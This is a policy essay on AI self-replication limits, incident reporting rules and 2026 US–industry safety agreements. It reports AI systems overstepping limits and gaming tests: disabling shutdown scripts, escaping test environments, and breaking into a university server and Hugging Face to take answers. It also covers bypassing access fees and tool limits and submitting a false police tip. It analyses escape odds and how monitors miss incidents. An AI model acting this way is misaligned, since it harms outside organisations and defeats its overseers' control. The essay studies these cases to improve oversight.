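The two groups disagreed partly because they tested different things. The Fudan systems used downloadable models, so they could access the files they needed, and the researchers had told them to make a copy. A closed frontier model would first have to get its weights off its developer's guarded servers, then find computers and a way to pay for them.

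Britain's AI Security Institute tested some of these harder steps. Models became better at obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks in controlled environments, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. Two models succeeded in 60% of the institute's self-replication tests, Hyperight reports. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, because they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

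If an AI system had to complete four independent steps to escape and succeeded at each 60% of the time, a single attempt would work about 13% of the time. At 90% per step, it would work 66% of the time. Even at 60% per step, a system that could make 20 attempts unnoticed would have a 94% chance of escaping at least once. Noticing failed attempts therefore matters as much as making each step difficult.

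The institute's figures date from December 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. TC260's framework cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. None of these models is said to have copied itself, but a model would need similar skills to copy itself and escape.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. It gave them ordinary jobs, such as keeping a service running under heavy demand, in a realistic imitation of a company's computing system. More than half of the 21 models exceeded the paper's threshold for uncontrolled replication. But engineers routinely run extra copies of a program when demand rises, and these agents had permission to use the machines. An agent that makes too many copies wastes its employer's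 money, which is a much smaller problem than an agent escaping.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an updated test that is closer to the feared situation. An automatic process keeps shutting down services to free up resources, and the researchers check whether the agent copies itself in response. Even then, an agent that copies itself may only be trying to do its assigned job. There is much better evidence that some systems can replicate than that they would do so against people's wishes.

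### What a ban could require

A ban on the *ability* to self-replicate would be hard to enforce. Software agents routinely copy files to servers and start programs, so removing the ability would make them much less useful. Russell and Zhang both signed a 2024 statement in Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval and help. If the Fudan result is right, some downloadable models could already do this by early 2025.

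A more practical ban would cover copying without permission, and would require developers to make it difficult:

- They would test before release whether a model can copy itself, and give the results to an authority.
- They would keep agents away from their own weights and limit how much data can leave the servers. At one gigabyte a day, a one-terabyte model would take almost three years to leave.
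- They would stop agents from renting computers or opening accounts without a person's approval.
- They would keep an off switch outside the agent's control and report any unauthorised copy at once.

The EU's AI Act provides a legal basis for some of these measures. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its preamble mentions models that make copies of themselves.

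Many Chinese experts think that fears of losing control of agents are overstated, according to Geopolitechs, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. These limits would probably stop most escapes, but somebody has to impose them, so the objection is also a good argument for requiring them. Official Chinese thinking has been moving in that direction. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the previous version of TC260's framework, and the 2026 version makes preventing it a basic principle. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

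Once a model's weights are public, none of the developer's precautions applies, and governments would depend on finding and removing copies quickly. Suppose each copy makes a new one every five days on average. If people remove each copy after three days, it leaves 0.6 successors on average, and one escape produces about 2.5 copies in total before they die out. If removal takes ten days, each copy leaves two successors, and the number grows until the system runs out of computers it can use. Cloud companies could speed up removal by checking who rents their machines and sharing warnings with each other.

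### The three measures and a large disaster

Russell's examples of a Chernobyl-scale disaster, from his 2025 interview, give a way to compare Zhang's measures.

| Disaster | Labels | Registration | Limits on self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on financial markets | No help | Could help suspend a legitimate firm's faulty agents | Would make an attacking system easier to shut down |
| Cyberattacks on communications | No help | Little help, since attackers wouldn't register | Would help most if the system spread by itself |
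| War or civil conflict through manipulated opinion | Some help against careless fakes, little against a government | Could expose some automated accounts | Little help |
| Engineered pandemic | No help | Little help | Little help |

Of the three measures, only limits on self-replication are aimed mainly at preventing a large disaster. People can usually end an AI failure by switching the system off, but that doesn't work if copies are running on computers nobody knows about. Registering agents is mostly useful for smaller accidents, though it could stop one company's faulty agents from causing a larger one. Labelling AI content addresses fraud and fake content, which already affect far more people than self-replication does.

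None of the measures does much to prevent an engineered pandemic, where the main danger is a person who gets help from a model. Prevention depends more on what information models provide and on whether laboratories that sell DNA check customers' orders.

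## Reporting AI incidents, and the Anthropic cases of October 2026

Nobody can shut down a runaway copy of an agent, or repair a faulty one, without knowing about it. On the panel, Tabassi wanted evidence-gathering to continue after release, and Finlay complained that companies' incident reports cannot be compared. By October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all acknowledged that their AI systems had taken unintended actions on real websites. The new incident-reporting laws probably didn't require Anthropic to disclose any of the cases it published that month.

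### What goes into a report

A good incident report lets an outsider work out what happened. It identifies the system and its version, the task, and the tools and permissions the system had. It also includes a timeline of events, the harm, how people noticed it, and what the company has changed since. A report on a near miss needs the same details, plus what prevented the harm.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has tried to standardise incident reporting. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) lists 29 items for a report, seven of them mandatory. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm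 is an "AI hazard", which covers most near misses. The framework is voluntary, so it sets no deadline, designates no authority to receive reports and carries no penalty.

A common form would solve only part of Finlay's problem. Say one company checks a million of its agents' jobs and reports ten incidents, while another checks 50,000 and reports two. The second company's rate is four times as high, even though it reported fewer incidents. A third company that checked nothing would report no incidents. To compare companies, an authority would also need to know how many jobs each one examined and how thoroughly.

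A customer who counted the disclosures of 2026 would learn more about how open each company is than about how safe its agents are. Anthropic published several reports of its own. OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May, and Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time.

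### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

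The FAA set up a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked in much the same way since:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
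2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter for details.
3. NASA removes the names and sends the identifying part of the form back to the reporter, who keeps it as proof.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It also puts anonymous reports in a public database.

If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it will normally waive the fine or suspension for anyone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection covers only unintentional mistakes, and doesn't apply to crimes, accidents or people with a recent violation. Accidents must be reported through a separate system. NASA has received more than two million reports, but they can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, because people choose what to send in.

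Near misses matter because they far outnumber disasters. In the earlier licensing example, a monitoring system and then a human reviewer check an agent's work. The agent attempts serious harm 1,000 times in a million tasks. The monitor stops 990 attempts, the reviewer stops nine, and one gets through. If the company reports only harm, the authority has one case to learn from, and hears of it only after someone has been harmed. If the company also reports the nine attempts the reviewer stopped, the authority can see that the monitor has a gap while the reviewer is still stopping what it misses.

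That only works if the warning reaches people who can use it. Chernobyl's operators never learned what went wrong at Leningrad in 1975.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) says many researchers expect costly safety measures to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. Near misses are preferable, but they attract less attention, and someone usually has to publicise them, as a newspaper did with Frances Kelsey and thalidomide.

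### The duties in force by December 2026

The European Union and two American states have written incident reporting into law. They define an incident quite differently.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | Set under national law |
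| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice gives 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
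| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| OECD framework | Incidents and hazards, voluntarily | None | None | None |

The European duty for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

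The code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting that second duty. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then update the report at least every four weeks and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident. A signatory must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was responsible. Signatories are also asked for data on near misses, but only those that may be connected to a serious incident that has already happened.

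California's definition has four parts. Three require actual harm: someone gains access to a model's weights and people die or are injured, developers lose control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk materializes. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth part, the only one that could cover a near miss, applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

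In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a broader bill that would have required developers to report a model acting without a user's request if this gave evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the bill much closer to California's law. The changes made compliance easier for companies working in both states, but they removed many of the early warnings the original bill would have provided.

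The state laws have also faced federal pressure. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have overridden either of the state laws by early December 2026. A future federal law could still remove the state duties without replacing them, which would leave American developers with no general duty to report incidents.

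### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic's October report was its third in just over two months. On 30 July the company had disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each test.

That search missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August in a set of transcripts the search had skipped, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error connected them to the real internet.

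Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

People could not have read 9.2 million transcripts, so using a model was reasonable, but it meant that one Claude model decided whether others had misbehaved. An outsider could check a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared. If they read 3,000 and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that Claude had missed an incident in fewer than about one in 1,000 transcripts. Among 9.2 million transcripts, that could still be up to 9,200 incidents.

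### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out on 9 October. It describes less serious behaviour, in four categories:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token (a digital key) or a fee.
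- It used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch pages.

In one case, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file it requested, and used it to copy the script's own code. It then used a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying the fee.

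Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Persistence is useful up to a point, because customers want an agent that tries another way when the first one fails. But the agent has to treat an access restriction differently from a broken link, even though both keep it from finishing the job.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. An automated process sent it to randomly chosen web pages to invent example tasks and carry them out. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about unsolved killings. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It then submitted the form with the name and contact details left blank.

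Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The company thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change. If that's right, the false tip had little to do with persistence. It happened because the instructions had this gap and the software didn't block form submissions. Singapore's framework recommends technical limits over instructions for this reason.

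The harm was small. After Anthropic told the police about the tip, they found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. There was no sign of a breach of police systems. The police still objected to an AI system posing as someone "with knowledge of a homicide", and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

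The delay was longer than two months. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. It alerted the police nine days later, on 7 October, and met them the next day. In its own report, Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, perhaps counting from that meeting. Either way, almost all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip. The police couldn't have noticed sooner either, because an anonymous tip from an agent looks like one from a person.

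Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the tip and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also built tools that blocked every described case in its tests, and is moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems. Anthropic conceded that training models to behave well isn't enough on its own, at least for now.

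Turning off internet access was a sensible precaution, but an agent that will work on the open web needs tests that resemble it, and a model may find it easier to recognise an offline imitation as a test. The company will probably have to restore some access eventually, for instance by letting agents read live pages but blocking anything they try to send.

Anthropic said all these cases had minimal impact. It is probably right about the ones it found, but it chose the categories, ran the search and judged the severity itself. It also withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't ask most of them for their accounts. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

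The Straits Times, using an agency report, wrongly listed the White House among the organisations affected. Anthropic's text says only that it briefed the White House about cases involving government agencies. A standard form with separate boxes for organisations affected and organisations informed would have prevented that mistake.

### Would the law have required a report?

The table applies the definitions to four of the October cases. It covers only these reporting rules. Other laws, such as those on unauthorised access to computers, might also apply.

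| Case | California, and New York from January | EU duty and code of practice | OECD terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | No, nobody was hurt | Very unlikely | Hazard |
| Commands run on a university's server | No | Possibly, if the breach counted as serious and the model fell under the Act | Possibly an incident |
| Database queried without paying the fee | No | Unlikely | Possibly an incident |
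| Shortened addresses used to get around limits | Very unlikely | No | Hazard at most |

Claude's use of shortened web addresses comes closest to the fourth part of California's definition, because Claude was getting around one of Anthropic's controls. But Anthropic would have had to report this only if Claude had used deception and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to argue about a tool for fetching web pages. The four earlier break-ins were more serious, but they didn't injure anyone either, so California's law probably didn't cover them. They are more likely to count as serious cybersecurity breaches under the European code.

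If the false tip had counted, Anthropic would have met California's deadline of 15 days from discovery, since it took nine, but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by about six days. Neither law would have addressed the 72 days before the discovery. A company can even benefit from not looking very hard if the deadline starts only when it finds a problem. To prevent this, a law would also have to require monitoring, for example by making developers check a minimum share of their agents' work within a week and record how they did it.

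A reporting rule that covers only developers might miss an incident that an outside tester sees first. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own from testing Claude Mythos 5, and an outside partner built the tests involved in Anthropic's four break-ins. Requiring both developers and testers to report would produce some duplicates, but an authority could match them by date and model.

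### When nobody knows whether AI was involved

Anthropic had transcripts showing exactly what Claude did, but failures elsewhere rarely come with such a record. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the FAA led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, and that Microsoft had ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

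Whether five large failures in a week could be chance depends on how common such failures are. If they happen at random about once a week on average, a week with five or more should occur roughly every five years. If they happen about once a month, such a week should occur only about once in 4,000 years. Without a consistent count of outages, people can't tell which rate is closer to the truth. They also tend to choose the week, and decide which failures belong in it, after noticing the cluster.

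AI may have played an indirect part in at least one case. AI systems have been finding security flaws faster than before, and organisations are hurrying to install the patches, which can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of patching. The outage might count as an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which includes harm that the use of AI leads to indirectly, but it would not under California's. The company whose model found the flaw might never hear about the outage, and the engineers who installed the patch might not know that AI had found the flaw.

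The International Health Regulations, which Mengesha offers as a model, are a partial answer. They require countries to report certain events to the World Health Organization quickly, while the cause may still be unclear. An operator of critical infrastructure could likewise report a serious outage with AI's role marked as "confirmed", "suspected", "ruled out" or "unknown", and correct the entry later. Investigators would also need records of which agents had access to the system and what they changed, because without them AI's role may never be established.

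### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies worry that an incident report will become evidence against them. If an agent harms someone, the victim's lawyer could use the developer's own account of what went wrong, so the developer has a reason to write as little as possible. In aviation, American courts can't admit the accident investigators' official reports in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and collect their own evidence. The FAA may also forgo a fine if an airline promptly discloses a violation and fixes it. AI developers could get similar treatment, except for deliberate violations or problems they had already promised to correct.

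Employees need protection too, since an engineer may know about a near miss that the company would rather not report. SB 53 protects certain staff who warn about catastrophic dangers. A scheme like NASA's would go further by accepting reports of small problems from anyone and keeping the senders' names confidential. The agency receiving the reports would need people who understand the technology, and California's Office of Emergency Services has long experience with wildfires and earthquakes but much less with language models.

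It is reasonable to keep a flaw secret while others could exploit it. Anthropic gave this risk as a reason for leaving out names and details, and publishing the university's flaw before its staff had repaired it would have been reckless. Publishing a flaw is usually safe once it has been fixed, so the developer could give the authority and the affected organisation the full account at once, then publish a shorter one after the repair or after a fixed period. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests. The authority would also have to guard its files well, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target for spy agencies.

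The hardest objection to answer is that compulsory reporting would overwhelm the authority with trivial reports. If only one in 100,000 of the transcripts Anthropic searched contained a minor unintended action, Anthropic alone would have to file more than 4,800 reports. A higher threshold would reduce the number but exclude near misses. Mengesha points out that badly set thresholds lead to false alarms, which damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, or to missed signals, which let harm build up.

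The solution is to ask for more detail about more serious incidents. A developer could report any serious harm or break-in individually within days and describe significant near misses once a month. For the rest, it could give only totals by category, along with the number of jobs it had checked. The false tip might merit a paragraph in the monthly report. If ten companies' totals for unauthorised form submissions all rose in the same quarter, the authority would know to investigate before such a submission did real damage.

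Nuclear regulators have something similar in the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 for events of no safety significance to 7, the level given to Chernobyl. AI incidents would be harder to grade because they have less in common than radiation leaks do. An AI failure might be a break-in, a false accusation or a slow change in how users feel about themselves. An authority could start with the most easily defined kinds, such as unauthorised access to a computer, and add others as it learned.

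Somebody also has to act on the reports. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios, such as a model copying itself off its developer's servers. Each would name the event that would trigger its plan and the resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and contradictions, such as two companies each expecting the other to shut down the affected servers. Companies will resist committing themselves because vague plans leave them freer to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha suggests making them post a bond that they would lose if the trigger occurred and they did nothing.

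## What governments and companies agreed to after May 2026

On the panel, Bhatia wanted regulators and industry to be in constant contact because the technology moves too fast for ordinary rules. He also warned that companies may shift their activity to countries with looser rules. American officials and the largest AI companies met repeatedly in the following months, but their agreements put almost no binding duties on the companies. There is little sign so far that companies are shifting their activity to other countries.

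The table lists the main American steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who it applies to | What it requires | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on frontier models | Federal agencies, and developers who volunteer | Agencies must create a test and a review scheme; developers may submit models | Nothing, for a developer that stays out |
| 12 June | Export-control directive (ended 30 June) | Anthropic | Keep two models from all foreign nationals | Fines or prosecution under export law |
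| 28 July | Letter from AI company employees | US government | Nothing; it is a request | Nothing |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, internal and outside auditing, a board committee | No stated penalty |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | The same six | Safety team and auditor by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January | No stated penalty |

### The June order

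Some of the contact Bhatia wanted began before he asked for it. On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

The White House was ready to sign a wider order later that month and had invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days.

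The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners.

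A developer can decline without breaking any rule. The order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so it is nearly the opposite of what Russell wanted. Its binding parts apply to the government. For example, agencies had to improve their cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and repairing software flaws. The clearinghouse is close to the sharing of threat intelligence that Bhatia recommended.

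On 4 August, three days after the 60 days ran out, officials discussed the finished review scheme with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The scheme reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. It appears to leave out models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

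Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the review. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know which kinds of model the scheme covers or who gets early access. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release the scheme.

### Two models withdrawn in June

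Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The company had released Fable widely only that week and disagreed with how the government handled the matter, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

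Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department ended the directive on 30 June. Another article by Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because they thought the model had similar abilities.

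These cases count against Bhatia's view that government is too slow for AI. Officials stopped a product within days of its release, using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. The problem was that AI developers, unlike aircraft makers, did not know in advance what standard they had to meet. The government had not published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so other developers could not learn from it what evidence would satisfy officials.

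The directive also put pressure on companies to take part in the voluntary scheme. After watching Anthropic lose its two newest products for 18 days, they had a good reason to show officials their next models early. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, complained to Nolan of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He has a point, although applicants for a licence would normally be told what they must do to pass, and these companies were not.

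### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

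The agents used two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. They found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other flaws to enter the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing.

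The June order would probably not have helped with the research system, because its review happens before a developer shares a model with others, and OpenAI said it never intended to release this one. A review that covered internal use would have had a better chance, but only if it began before the test of what the models could do, since the damage happened during that test.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI systems might soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A few days later, the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison 2026). The signatories included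 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause, only the ability to arrange one later, because each company and country faces too much competition to slow down alone. The letter's remedy is a way for rivals to check that everyone is slowing down, but Tan, whose model describes this race, doubts that such a remedy will last.

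Such tools would take time to build. To verify a slowdown, inspectors would need to know roughly how much computing power each company was using and how much of it went into training new models. They would also need access in China. This work would be very hard to finish if it started after a disaster, so the letter's request for it is a better answer to the unnamed executive's fatalism than a demand for an immediate pause would have been.

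### From Coxon's resignation to the White House accord

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that AI executives privately fear a catastrophe while racing to build the technology that could cause it (Euronews, *'A gamble with our lives': ex-Anthropic researcher warns of AI 'catastrophe'*, 2026). Russell had been saying something similar about executives he wouldn't name. Coxon's account adds to Russell's because he had worked at one of the companies and gave his own name, though he too was describing what other people think in private.

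Some of his former colleagues were equally blunt in public. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by asking senators to meet about the danger. The resignation put AI safety in the spotlight, as *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) phrased it, but it placed no obligation on anyone.

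Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Three weeks after Coxon's resignation became news, Amodei and the leaders of five other companies went to the White House and signed an agreement that does not include a slowdown.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. The term is the administration's name for all AI. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its main terms:

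- Each company sets up "robust internal controls" on its AI systems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses whether those controls work.
- A committee of the company's board reads the reports of internal and external auditors.

The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking or otherwise entering systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This promise quite directly addresses the summer's incidents. CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) says the deal also includes biosecurity measures.

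Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord states that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law, but sets no date or condition for doing so.

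*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. The accord covers Meta. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

### Deadlines without penalties

Trump assigned the follow-up to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force had to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". It formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

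The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

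Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive its first report in 2028 and still meet every deadline.

Each company also sets its own standard. One company might allow its agents to enter an outside system without permission once in 10,000 jobs, while another allows it once in ten million. Both could pass audits against their own standards, even though the first company's agents would break into outside systems 1,000 times as often. An outside auditor would be more useful if all six companies had to meet the same standard and the auditor's conclusions were public.

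A company that ignored the accord might still face legal trouble, because American law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers or investors. One that advertised an audit it never commissioned, for example, could be sued. Nobody appears to have tested this with the accord. The more practical pressure comes from the government, which showed in June that it could withdraw a model it objected to.

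### Anthropic's three proposals

Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than the accord contains, but its proposals have varied. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June. In October, Politico published a bill the company had been circulating in Congress, and in November, Amodei outlined a third plan.

The June framework applies to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publicly review it.

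Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Anthropic also wants some way to block dangerous models and offers several versions. In the stronger ones, an agency could itself bar a developer from releasing more models until the developer corrected a violation, and in extreme cases could restrict models already in use. In a weaker version, the agency would have to ask a court to do this.

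This still falls short of licensing, because a developer could release a model without waiting for an authority to accept its evidence. The evaluator might not publish a review of the risks until after the next six-monthly report. The agency could then stop the developer's next model, but a dangerous one would already be in use.

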